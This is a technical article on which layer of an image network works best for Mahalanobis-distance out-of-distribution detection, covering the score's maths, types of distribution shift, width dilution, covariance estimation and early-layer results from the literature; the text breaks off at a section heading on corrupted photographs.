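# Which Network Layer to Use for Mahalanobis-Distance Out-of-Distribution Detection

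## The distance score, the layers and the kinds of shift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because a neural network gives an answer, often a confident one, for any image of the right size, even if its training did not prepare it for that image. One common detector uses a statistical distance, the Mahalanobis distance, to measure how far the network's internal values for a new input lie from those for the training data. This distance can be measured at many stages, or layers, of the network, and the result depends heavily on which layer is used.

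In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained ResNet18, a standard image network, to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. No patient in the training scans had an implanted device, and they tested whether the distance could distinguish scans with pacemakers from ordinary ones. At the last hidden layer, where the distance is usually measured, it barely separated the two groups, scoring 57.1 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Changing only the layer, to the best inner stage, raised the score to 75.1.

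### Layers and features

An image network takes a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional network, the basic operation is a small filter, often three positions by three, that slides over the grid and computes how strongly the patch at each position matches the filter's pattern. A layer has many filters, so it outputs many grids, called channels. The next layer slides its own filters over those grids, so it detects combinations of the earlier patterns, and each of its numbers depends on a larger patch of the original image.

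A layer's features are the numbers it outputs for a given input. An inner layer can output hundreds of grids, called channels, with hundreds of positions each. That is far too many numbers for a simple statistical model, so detectors usually average each channel over its positions and keep one number per channel. The average reflects how much of a pattern the image contains but not where the pattern is. The last layer before the classifier is called the penultimate layer, or the last hidden layer. Its features (512 numbers in a typical ResNet) feed a linear classifier that outputs one score per class, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities.

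Training does not specify what the inner layers should represent, but the features they learn follow a regular order from shallow to deep. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018) visualizes individual channels in a ten-layer convolutional network for microscope images of cells. The first couple of layers show blocks of colour and edges, and later layers show textures and patterns, then shapes. *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet* (2021) describes the same progression, from shallow neurons that respond to colour to deep ones that respond to differences between classes. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) reports that vision transformers, the other main family of image networks, largely follow this order too, although their design does not impose it.

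A late layer can still respond to simple features such as colour. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, a deeper relative of ResNet18, and measured how early in the network a linear readout could recover each one. Colours and lines were recoverable from the early blocks onward, while the most complex features became recoverable only at the end. Because all 10,000 features came from the penultimate layer, the simple ones were still present there. Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, had carried them forward. Whether a distance computed at that layer reacts to a change of colour depends on how the distance weighs the features against each other.

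### The Mahalanobis score

An OOD detector scores how unusual each input is and flags the input if its score exceeds a threshold. A common threshold lets 95% of ID inputs through, and setting it requires no OOD examples.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the Mahalanobis score for networks that have already finished training. The procedure first runs the $N$ training images through the network and records the feature vector $f(x_i)$ of each at the chosen layer. For every class $c$, with $N_c$ training images, it computes the mean

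$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i).$$

It then computes a single covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary and co-vary around their class means:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top.$$

Because all classes use the same matrix, the literature speaks of a shared or tied covariance. (Practice varies: Anthony and Kamnitsas fitted a separate matrix for each class.) The score of a new input $x$ is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by that covariance:

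$$M(x) = \min_c\, \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the distance, so high values mean familiar inputs. This only reverses the ranking of the inputs.

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a deviation from the mean count for more in directions where the features vary less. In an example with two features, one class has its mean at (5, 5) and another has its mean at (11, 5). Within each class, the first feature has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. Point A at (7, 5) and point B at (5, 7) are both 2 units from the first mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances from it are 2²/4 = 1 for A and 2²/0.25 = 16 for B. The second class mean is farther from both points (4 for A, 25 for B), so the scores are 1 and 16. If the features of each class followed a Gaussian,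 a bell curve in several dimensions, 95% of them would lie within a squared Mahalanobis distance of 5.99 from their own mean. A detector with that threshold accepts A and flags B.

Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation between features. Suppose both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the mean is at the origin. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, and none of their coordinates is unusual by itself. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.1 and 10, because the two features tend to rise together and in the second point one is high while the other is low.

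The general rule is easiest to read along the principal directions of the training features, the axes along which their variation separates into uncorrelated parts. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the squared distance to a mean as

$$\sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the input's offset along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features in that direction. A small offset where the training data hardly vary can outweigh a large one where they vary a lot. *ReMaD* (2026) puts the same fact another way: the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance after a "whitening" step that removes correlations and rescales every direction to variance one. The drawback, which *ReMaD* also points out, is that a nearly constant direction may hold only noise, and the rescaling magnifies noise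 as readily as signal.

### What the Gaussian argument justifies

Why should class means and one shared covariance describe a network's features at all? Lee and colleagues start from the classifier. Suppose the features of each class do follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$, and that class $c$ makes up a share $\beta_c$ of the data. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class for a feature vector $f$. The exponent of each Gaussian contains the term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$, which is identical for all classes because they share $\Sigma$, so it cancels. What remains is

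$$P(y=c\mid f) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c\big)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\!\big(\mu_{c'}^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\mu_{c'}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_{c'} + \log\beta_{c'}\big)}.$$

This is a softmax classifier with weights $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}$ and the remaining terms as the bias. Because a softmax classifier has the same form as a Gaussian model with shared covariance, Lee and colleagues infer that the features feeding a trained softmax "might" be Gaussian too.

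Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax, but many other feature distributions lead to the same softmax, so a softmax classifier's features may not be Gaussian. OOD detection also needs the term that cancelled. If the two classes are equally common, the formula assigns point A to the first class with 82% probability and point B with 99%. The classifier is more confident about B, even though B fits the data worse, because B's unusual second feature doesn't affect the choice between the two classes. This is a good reason to use a distance instead of the softmax probability. It also means that a classifier can be very accurate even if its features don't follow the assumed bell curve in the directions that cancel.

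Lee and colleagues offered some evidence that the Gaussian model fits the features. Assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier. This shows that the means and covariance preserve what separates the classes, but not that the features are Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi call the shared covariance implausible even at the penultimate layer. A softmax compares feature vectors largely by their angle, so each class tends to stretch away from the origin in its own direction, and no single covariance matrix fits classes stretched in different directions.

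Even if the argument holds, it applies only to the penultimate features, because only they enter the softmax directly. Many nonlinear operations separate an early layer from the classifier, so we can't infer how early features are distributed from the form of the classifier. We can still compute the distance at an early layer, since it requires only that layer's means and covariance. Lee and colleagues used lower layers because, in a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, they found that the inner layers often separated OOD images better than the final features did. They then combined the scores of several layers. The penultimate layer nevertheless remained the default, and *MahaVar* (2026) starts from penultimate features and the same Gaussian assumption.

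### Changed appearance and new classes

An input can be out-of-distribution in two ways. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the appearance of the input changes, for example because of a different scanner, worse light or more noise. In semantic novelty, also called semantic shift, the input belongs to a class on which the network never trained. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images $P(x)$ that leaves the relation of labels to images $P(y\mid x)$ unchanged, and semantic shift as the appearance of new labels that have no overlap with the training labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, with a recognition system's first bicycle as an example of semantic novelty and operation at night as an example of covariate shift.

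Real cases are harder to classify. In their survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) count an X-ray with an implant as covariate shift, because the patient belongs to an unfamiliar group but the diagnosis in question is the same. But a pacemaker is also an object that the network did not see in training, and other medical researchers group unseen artefacts with unseen diseases. The kind of shift depends on the task as much as on the image. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier for dogs and vehicles that receives a picture of a cat. The cat belongs to a new class if the network learned "dog", but is an unusual example of a known class if it learned "animal".

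Benchmarks also distinguish near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD data, which hardly resemble them at all. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a large comparison of detectors by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, includes tests of networks trained on the ten object classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset. These tests use photographs of other objects as near-OOD data, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD data. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to judge closeness by meaning, so they sorted the test sets by how hard they were to detect. "Far" on that benchmark therefore roughly means "easy to detect", and it does not identify which kind of shift made the data easy.

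Test sets usually contain both semantic and covariate shift, because researchers tend to get their new classes from a new dataset, which has its own cameras, framing and processing. In *OpenMIBOOD*, the medical benchmark of Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), the near-OOD tissue slides differ from the training slides in tumour type or species and, in most cases, in scanner or stain as well. Yang and colleagues tried to isolate semantic novelty by choosing 637 new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet itself came from and having people check the images by hand. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, dropped the sharp boundary and sorted images into a grid of eight levels of semantic shift by eight of covariate shift. Mixed shifts matter for the choice of layer because a layer that does well on a mixed test set may have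 detected the new classes or only the new camera.

### Two measures of success

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random ID input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The 57.1 from the pacemaker case means a scan with a pacemaker scored as more unusual than an ordinary scan about 57 times in 100. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing layers, but a working detector needs one.

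FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A detector can do well on AUROC and still do poorly on FPR95. When Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers, the plain penultimate-layer score reached an AUROC of 93.9%, but its FPR95 was about 45%.

Neither measure determines in advance which layer the features should come from. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, write that the most informative layer "depends strongly on the ID dataset and OOD type". The person who installs a detector knows the ID dataset but generally not the OOD type. The formula accepts features from any depth, and the only theoretical argument for a particular depth favours the layer that did so poorly on the pacemakers.

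## What the calculation does at each depth

At an inner layer, the calculation starts by averaging each channel over its positions. Take the second of ResNet18's four stages and an input of 224 by 224 pixels. The stage outputs 128 channels of 28 by 28 positions, or 100,352 numbers. Writing $h_k(p)$ for the value of channel $k$ at position $p$, and $P$ for the number of positions (784 here), the detector computes

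$$z_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p h_k(p)$$

for each channel and keeps the 128 averages as the feature vector $z$. The class means, a 128-by-128 covariance matrix and the score of a new image then follow from these vectors by the formulas given earlier.

### What averaging loses

The averages ignore position, so shuffling the 784 positions of the feature map would not change the score. Averaging also dilutes the effect of small anomalies. An object that raises a channel by 10 over 5% of the positions raises the channel's average by only 0.5. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) looked for defects in images from an industrial inspection dataset. They chose averaging for its simplicity and suggested that smaller anomalies might need another way of aggregating the feature maps.

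Some detectors keep more of the spatial layout. *PaDiM* (2020) fits a separate Gaussian at each image position, which lets it show where a defect is, but this only makes sense if a given position shows the same part of the object in every image. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a compromise from medical imaging that repeatedly averages small neighbourhoods until fewer than 10,000 numbers remain. That can still be a lot for a covariance matrix, and most work on classifiers averages over all positions.

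### What linear steps cannot change

Many of the operations between one depth and the next are linear, and the Mahalanobis distance is indifferent to most of them. Suppose a step multiplies the feature vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and adds a constant vector $b$, so that $z' = Az + b$. The class means become $\mu'_c = A\mu_c + b$ and the covariance becomes $\Sigma' = A\Sigma A^\top$. The new squared distance is

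$$(z-\mu_c)^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}A\,(z-\mu_c) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c),$$

which is the old one. In the earlier two-feature example, doubling the second feature changes point B's offset from 2 to 4 and the variance from 0.25 to 1, so the squared distance stays at 16.

A linear step that isn't invertible can only lower the distance. To see this, write the squared distance as a maximum over all weighted sums of the features:

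$$\max_{w}\frac{\big(w^\top(z-\mu_c)\big)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

The fraction is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the class mean on the weighted sum $w$, so the Mahalanobis distance is the largest number of standard deviations on any weighted sum. Any weighted sum of the new features $Az$ is also a weighted sum of the old ones, so the maximum over the new sums can't exceed the maximum over the old ones. If $A$ drops a dimension, some of the old sums are no longer available. Since the distance to each class can't increase, the distance to the nearest class can't either.

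The bound applies to each input's distance, not to AUROC. Dropping a direction lowers the distances of both ID and OOD inputs, and it may improve AUROC if the direction held only noise. When AUROC changes between two depths, the cause must be a nonlinear step, lost dimensions, pooling, or error in the estimated means and covariance.

Batch normalisation is a standard component of convolutional networks. During training, it rescales each channel with statistics from the current batch of images. After training, those statistics are fixed, and *Batch Normalization* (2015) notes that the operation becomes a linear transform, which multiplies each activation by one constant and adds another. The result is the same whether this happens before or after averaging over positions. Batch normalisation therefore leaves the Mahalanobis score unchanged, provided that no channel's scale is zero, which would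 erase that channel, and that the covariance is the plain one, without the regularisation described below.

Convolutions are also linear, but they act on the grids before averaging. Each filter weight multiplies a slightly shifted copy of a channel, and a small shift barely changes the channel's average except through the image border. The averaged output is therefore roughly a fixed linear combination of the averaged inputs, so the convolution by itself adds almost nothing to the score. Stride-2 convolutions are an exception because different filter weights multiply values from different subsets of positions.

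### Why the ReLU matters before averaging

The ReLU, the nonlinear step in most convolutional networks, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. If a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour along a row of stripes with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, its outputs before the ReLU alternate between 1 and −1. Over a long row, these outputs average about zero. On a flat patch every output is zero, so the average is about the same for the stripes and the flat patch.

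The variance scaling in the Mahalanobis distance can't fix this. When we add up the differences along a row, the intermediate pixels cancel and only the last pixel minus the first remains. Magnifying that remainder only compares the two ends of the row and gives no information about the stripes in between.

With a ReLU before the averaging, the outputs on the stripes become 1, 0, 1, 0, which average 0.5, while the flat patch still gives zero. Fainter stripes, alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, give 0.1. The averaged feature now measures how much fine contrast the image contains, which blur, noise or a different scanner would change. Similarly, a bright square on a dark background produces positive differences at its left edge and equal negative ones at its right edge. These cancel in a plain average, but after a ReLU only the left edge contributes to the average.

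*Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) gives the general argument for why a nonlinear step has to come before the averaging. If a filter's weights sum to zero, its output averages to zero for every image, and adding another linear step that treats all positions alike doesn't change that. The paper uses the absolute value as the nonlinear step, while a ReLU keeps the positive outputs and sets the negative ones to zero.

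This would explain why Anthony and Kamnitsas generally found higher AUROC after a ReLU than after the convolution and batch normalisation just before it. They report only the measured pattern, and the explanation is an inference from the arithmetic. Using features from after the ReLU may not always improve detection, because the ReLU discards negative values and some shifts may show up mainly in those values.

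### Dilution in wide layers

A layer's width (its number of channels) affects the score even if the layer represents the shift perfectly. Suppose the features of ID images follow a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions and the detector knows the true mean and covariance. After the scaling, the squared distance is a sum of $d$ independent squared standard normal variables, so it has a chi-squared distribution with mean $d$ and variance $2d$.

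Now let a shift move OOD images by three standard deviations along one direction and leave the others alone. This adds 9 to the mean score, and the variance becomes $2d+36$. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score has mean 9 and variance $4d+36$. If we treat that difference as normally distributed,

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{9}{\sqrt{4d+36}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

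| Channels $d$ | Mean ID score | Standard deviation of ID score | AUROC for the same shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 11.3 | 70% |
| 128 | 128 | 16.0 | 65% |
| 256 | 256 | 22.6 | 61% |
| 512 | 512 | 32.0 | 58% |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 64.0 | 54% |

The first four widths are those of ResNet18's stages, and the last is that of a ResNet50's penultimate layer. A detector that used only the shifted direction would reach an AUROC of about 97%. The other directions add only random variation, and the more of them there are, the harder it is to detect the average increase of 9 that the shift adds to the squared distance. To get back to 70% at a width of 512, the shift would have to be about 4.9 standard deviations instead of 3.

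So an early layer can beat a late one on a narrow shift simply because it has fewer channels. This advantage disappears if the shift spreads across more directions as the layers widen. For example, a shift of three standard deviations in each of ten directions adds 90 to the squared distance. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the assumption of Gaussian features with a shared covariance often fits real features poorly, so the percentages in this example illustrate the mechanism and don't predict results on a particular network.

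This mechanism appears in real networks. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a network on the hundred object classes of CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 images as OOD data. They split the score by principal direction. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, OOD images lay clearly farther out than ID images. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, but those directions contributed a large part of the total score, and AUROC was only 75.0%. In a simulation where the groups differed in a single dimension, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 83.1%, and a version that cancelled the uninformative dimensions separated the groups perfectly.

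*ReMaD* drops the low-variance directions to avoid magnifying noise, but these directions can be useful for detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested a CIFAR-10 network with photographs of house numbers as OOD data. The nine directions with the most variance were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, while the remaining 503 reached only 20.5%. For OOD detection, the nine gave an AUROC of 88.1% and the other 503 gave 94.1%, slightly more than all 512 together.

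The two studies may disagree because they used different OOD data. Ren and colleagues tested new object classes, which plausibly differ along the directions that separate classes, while the other study used house numbers, which also look quite unlike the training photographs. With only one dataset pair from each study, this explanation is tentative. *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) repeated this kind of analysis on a range of pretrained image models. No fixed cut-off would have suited them all, because some needed only a few directions for their best detection, others needed nearly all of them, and one vision transformer did best with just the lower-variance half.

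### Estimating the covariance

So far the true covariance has been known. In practice the detector must estimate it from training features. For a layer of width $d$, the matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, a number that grows with the square of the width, from 2,080 for 64 channels to 131,328 for 512. The number of training images is the same at every layer, so the estimates are worse at wider layers.

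One consequence is that training images look more ordinary than they should. With the plain covariance estimate, the average squared distance of the $n$ training vectors from their own mean is always exactly $d$, because the fit has adapted to them. For new Gaussian data from the same source, the average is roughly

$$d\,\frac{n}{n-d}.$$

With 5,000 images, the inflation is about 1% for 64 channels and 67% for 2,000 channels. With 2,000 channels, a threshold that accepts 95% of the training images would reject nearly every new ID image. The threshold should therefore be set on ID images that were not used in the fit.

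Estimation error also hides real shifts. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated two Gaussian classes and moved the OOD data 8 standard deviations from the nearer one. With 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 training points per class, AUROC fell to about 50%, which is chance level. Dilution alone would have lowered it to about 76% (the formula above, with 64 in place of 9), so estimation error caused the rest of the drop. With 10,000 points per class, the detector recovered much of the loss. In another simulation, a shift of 32 was easy to detect despite the estimation error, which fits the method's good reputation on data far from the training set.

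The same thing happens with real features. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, trained a language model on five examples per class to sort chatbot requests, and extracted 768 features from its last hidden layer. AUROC was 85.0% when they estimated the covariance from the 60 training examples, and 98.9% when they used about 30,000 examples with the same model and features. Most of the gain came with the first 400 examples. The features contained the necessary information in both cases, so a poor score at some layer doesn't show that the layer lacks information about the shift.

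Skipping the pooling step makes the problem extreme. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2023) fitted a Gaussian to all 98,304 features at the narrowest point of a liver-segmentation network, using 337 training scans. The average distance was 1,203 for training scans and 1.47 billion for ID test scans. OOD scans, defined here as those the network segmented poorly, averaged 1.52 billion, and AUROC was 51%. Average pooling raised AUROC to 76%, and reducing the features to two principal components raised it to 90%. These are the best results from a search over many settings, on 27 test scans, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the failure without any reduction is clear.

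#### When the matrix has no usable inverse

A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ points can have variance in at most $n-1$ directions. If $d$ is larger than that, some directions have zero estimated variance, so the matrix is singular and has no inverse. A ReLU can cause this even with plenty of images, because a channel that is zero for all of them has no variance. Rippel and colleagues had this problem with ResNet features, where a simpler distance that divides each feature by its own standard deviation often failed.

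The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which skips the directions without variance. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the covariance matrix in Lee and colleagues' method often lacks full rank and needs a pseudo-inverse. However, the pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to a channel that was inactive on every training image, even if it responds strongly to a new one, which is good evidence that the new image is unfamiliar. A nearly singular matrix causes the opposite problem, because a direction whose estimated variance is tiny by chance gets an enormous weight.

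Regularisation avoids both extremes by putting a floor under the variances. *PaDiM* adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. Rippel and colleagues and Talur and colleagues use shrinkage, which mixes the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\bar\lambda\, I,$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance over all directions and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. (The Ledoit-Wolf method computes a suitable $\rho$ from the data.) With $\rho = 0.1$ and an average variance of 1, a direction with variance 0.01 ends up at 0.109, so its weight in the score drops from 100 to about 9. In the five-example setting, shrinkage with this $\rho$ raised the AUROC of Talur and colleagues from 85.1% to 94.4%, without any additional data.

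Shrinkage suppresses noise in low-variance directions, but it also suppresses any signal there, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found plenty. It also removes the invariance derived above. The identity matrix treats all channels as if they had the same units, so rescaling a channel, as batch normalisation does, changes the result. Two papers that measure "the same layer", one before batch normalisation and the other after, can therefore get different scores from identical information.

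#### One matrix or several

Fitting a separate covariance matrix for each class, as Anthony and Kamnitsas do, allows classes to have different shapes but leaves less data to estimate each matrix. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images for a shared matrix but only 5,000 for each class's own. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) tests models that give each class its own covariance but use a common prior to tie them together. The version with full matrices stopped improving at 128 dimensions. A version with diagonal matrices, which keep each feature's variance and ignore correlations, beat the shared matrix on near-OOD data at every width.

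But more flexible covariance estimates don't reliably improve detection. Maciejewski and colleagues compared four distances on the penultimate features of two networks. For a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 photographs as OOD data, AUROC was 78.2% with a shared covariance matrix, 85.9% with one matrix per class, and 87.4% with Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance. For a CIFAR-100 network with house numbers as OOD data, Euclidean distance had the lowest AUROC at 75.2%, the shared matrix reached 81.8%, and per-class variances without correlations did best at 85.9%.

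Estimating the covariance can still improve detection considerably. Rippel and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance, using a shrinkage estimate of the covariance, with Euclidean distance at nine depths of one network. The Mahalanobis distance did better at all nine. Its AUROC was 60.3% at the first depth and 96.7% at the seventh, the best, compared with 44.5% and 82.9% for Euclidean distance.

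### Scores from different layers

Adding scores from different layers to cover more kinds of shift lets a wide layer dominate the sum, even when that layer doesn't help detect the shift. As the table above shows, under the Gaussian assumptions, ID scores average 64 with a standard deviation of 11 at a 64-channel layer, and 512 with a standard deviation of 32 at a 512-channel layer. Only the difference in spread affects how the sum ranks inputs, because the averages add the same constant to every input's score. If the two scores vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation of about 34, so an input that raises the narrow layer's score by 34, about three standard deviations there, raises the sum by only one.

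Taking the square root first removes much of the imbalance. For Gaussian features, the unsquared distance has a standard deviation of about 0.7 at any of these widths. This may partly explain why Rippel and colleagues reached an AUROC of 94.8% by adding unsquared distances from all nine depths with equal weights, though their best single depth did better.

The spread depends on more than width. A poorly estimated covariance inflates the scores of new images, by about 1% at 64 channels and 11% at 512 if the fit used 5,000 images. Features with heavier tails than a Gaussian widen the spread further. Because width alone doesn't determine the right correction, Anthony and Kamnitsas measure the mean and standard deviation of each layer's scores on the training data and use them to rescale the scores before adding them across layers.

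## How early and middle layers catch changes in appearance

A shift can affect a layer's Mahalanobis score only if it changes that layer's averaged features. The first filters of a convolutional network respond to edges, colours and fine textures whatever object the image shows, so a softer lens or a new tissue stain changes their average outputs directly. Later layers build their features from these outputs, but classification training favours later features that are insensitive to such changes.

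### Why training weakens the signal in later layers

Training adjusts the network to predict labels. If brightness varies in the same way within every class, it doesn't help with that task, and it adds random variation to any feature that depends on it. Suppose a late feature is

$$u = s + kb,$$

where $s$ carries the information about the class and $b$ is brightness. In one class $s$ averages 1 and in the other −1, with a variance of 0.25 within each class. Brightness has a variance of 1 and the same distribution in both classes. If everything is Gaussian and $k=1$, a classifier that divides the classes at $u=0$ gets 18.6% of images wrong. With $k=0.1$ it gets only 2.5% wrong, so training pushes $k$ towards zero.

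Now a new camera raises brightness by three standard deviations. An early feature that measures only $b$ moves by a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9. The late feature moves by

$$\frac{(3k)^2}{0.25+k^2},$$

which is 7.2 for $k=1$ but only 0.35 for $k=0.1$. The smaller weight that made the classifier more accurate also made the new camera almost undetectable from $u$.

This favours discarding brightness in later layers, but doesn't force every feature there to lose it. Fel and colleagues showed that colour information can survive up to the penultimate layer through residual connections. A score computed from a late layer may therefore still react to a colour change if the surviving features vary little enough among the training images.

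*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) formally analyzes the extreme case in which a shift changes the distribution of the early features but not that of the late features. In that case, the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under the OOD and ID distributions, equals 1 for every value of the late features, so no detector that uses only those features can do better than guessing. The paper also argues that early features alone would miss a shift confined to the late ones.

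In an ordinary feed-forward network, the complete output of an early layer determines the output of every later layer, so it contains at least as much information about any shift. Detection from the first layer can still do worse in practice than detection from a later one, partly because the detector keeps only channel averages, and the average amount of edge or colour in an image reveals little about which object the image shows.

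Some changes in appearance also affect shapes more than textures. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), a study of OOD detection under image corruptions, notes that blur mainly affects low-level features, while elastic distortion, which bends the image, impairs higher-level ones. The best layer therefore probably varies even among shifts that leave the classes unchanged.

### The first layer-by-layer results

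Lee and colleagues found early evidence in tests on small photographs. They trained a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which layers reuse the outputs of earlier ones, on CIFAR-10 and computed the Mahalanobis score at the end of each block. They tested the scores on scenes from LSUN, objects from TinyImageNet, house numbers, and images altered by DeepFool, an attack that makes small changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it. Scores from earlier blocks often detected these images better than scores from the final features, notably for LSUN, TinyImageNet and DeepFool. Results on a ResNet followed similar trends.

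Their explanation was that low-level features hold more "input-specific information". The DeepFool result fits this, because the attack is designed to push the final features towards a wrong class. The score measures the distance to the nearest class mean, so a successfully attacked image can look like an ordinary member of that class. The inner layers also helped with images of house numbers. When Lee and colleagues added the inner-layer scores to the penultimate-layer score on a ResNet, FPR95 fell from about 45% to about 9%. However, they had fitted the layer weights with example OOD images, which makes this a favourable test.

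In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) proposed using a single early layer. At each layer, they averaged the absolute values within each channel and fitted a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training features. They chose the layer with the lowest detection error on an example OOD dataset. Their score is not a Mahalanobis distance, because it uses neither class means nor a covariance matrix.

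In a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, layer 13 worked best for each of four OOD datasets: TinyImageNet, the scene collections LSUN and iSUN, and house numbers. The detector at that layer reached AUROCs between 98.3% and 99.1%. A Mahalanobis score computed near the network's output reached only 73% to 74% on the first three datasets, but 96.6% on house numbers. These comparisons change both the detector and the layer, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the layer.

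Abdelzad and colleagues also plotted the features in two dimensions. At the penultimate layer, the in-distribution CIFAR-10 images formed ten clusters, one per class, and a detector had to distinguish the OOD images from all ten. At the chosen early layer, the CIFAR-10 images formed a single cluster, with the OOD images outside it. They interpret this to mean that late features describe what is special to each class, while early features describe what the whole dataset has in common.

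They concluded that the choice of OOD dataset does not affect the approximate position of the best layer. Four datasets are weak evidence for this, especially since three of them consist of ordinary photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. In their own experiments, the best layer depended on the training data and the network. It was layer 9 for the same ResNet design trained on CIFAR-100, and the second convolutional layer for a VGG-16 (an older network without residual connections) trained on CIFAR-10. Later studies found that it also depends on the OOD data.

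#### Artefacts from shrinking the photographs

Shrinking the images may itself have favoured early layers. *CSI* (2020) reports that the popular resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet contain artificial noise from faulty image operations. A score that measures only how smooth an image is, without any neural network, could detect these images by this noise, but such scores no longer worked when the paper resized the original photographs properly. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) traces the noise to files that Liang and colleagues released in 2017, which many later studies reused.

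*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) tested the effect of resizing by running several detectors on the same LSUN photographs, shrunk with different interpolation methods. Detection performance varied strongly with the interpolation method, although the scenes were identical.

Resizing noise changes fine texture, which early filters pick up easily, so some of the early-layer advantage on LSUN and TinyImageNet may reflect how the images were prepared rather than their content. Resizing can't explain the early-layer advantage on every dataset, because the DeepFool images started as CIFAR-10 images and the house-number images already come in the right size.

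### Corrupted photographs

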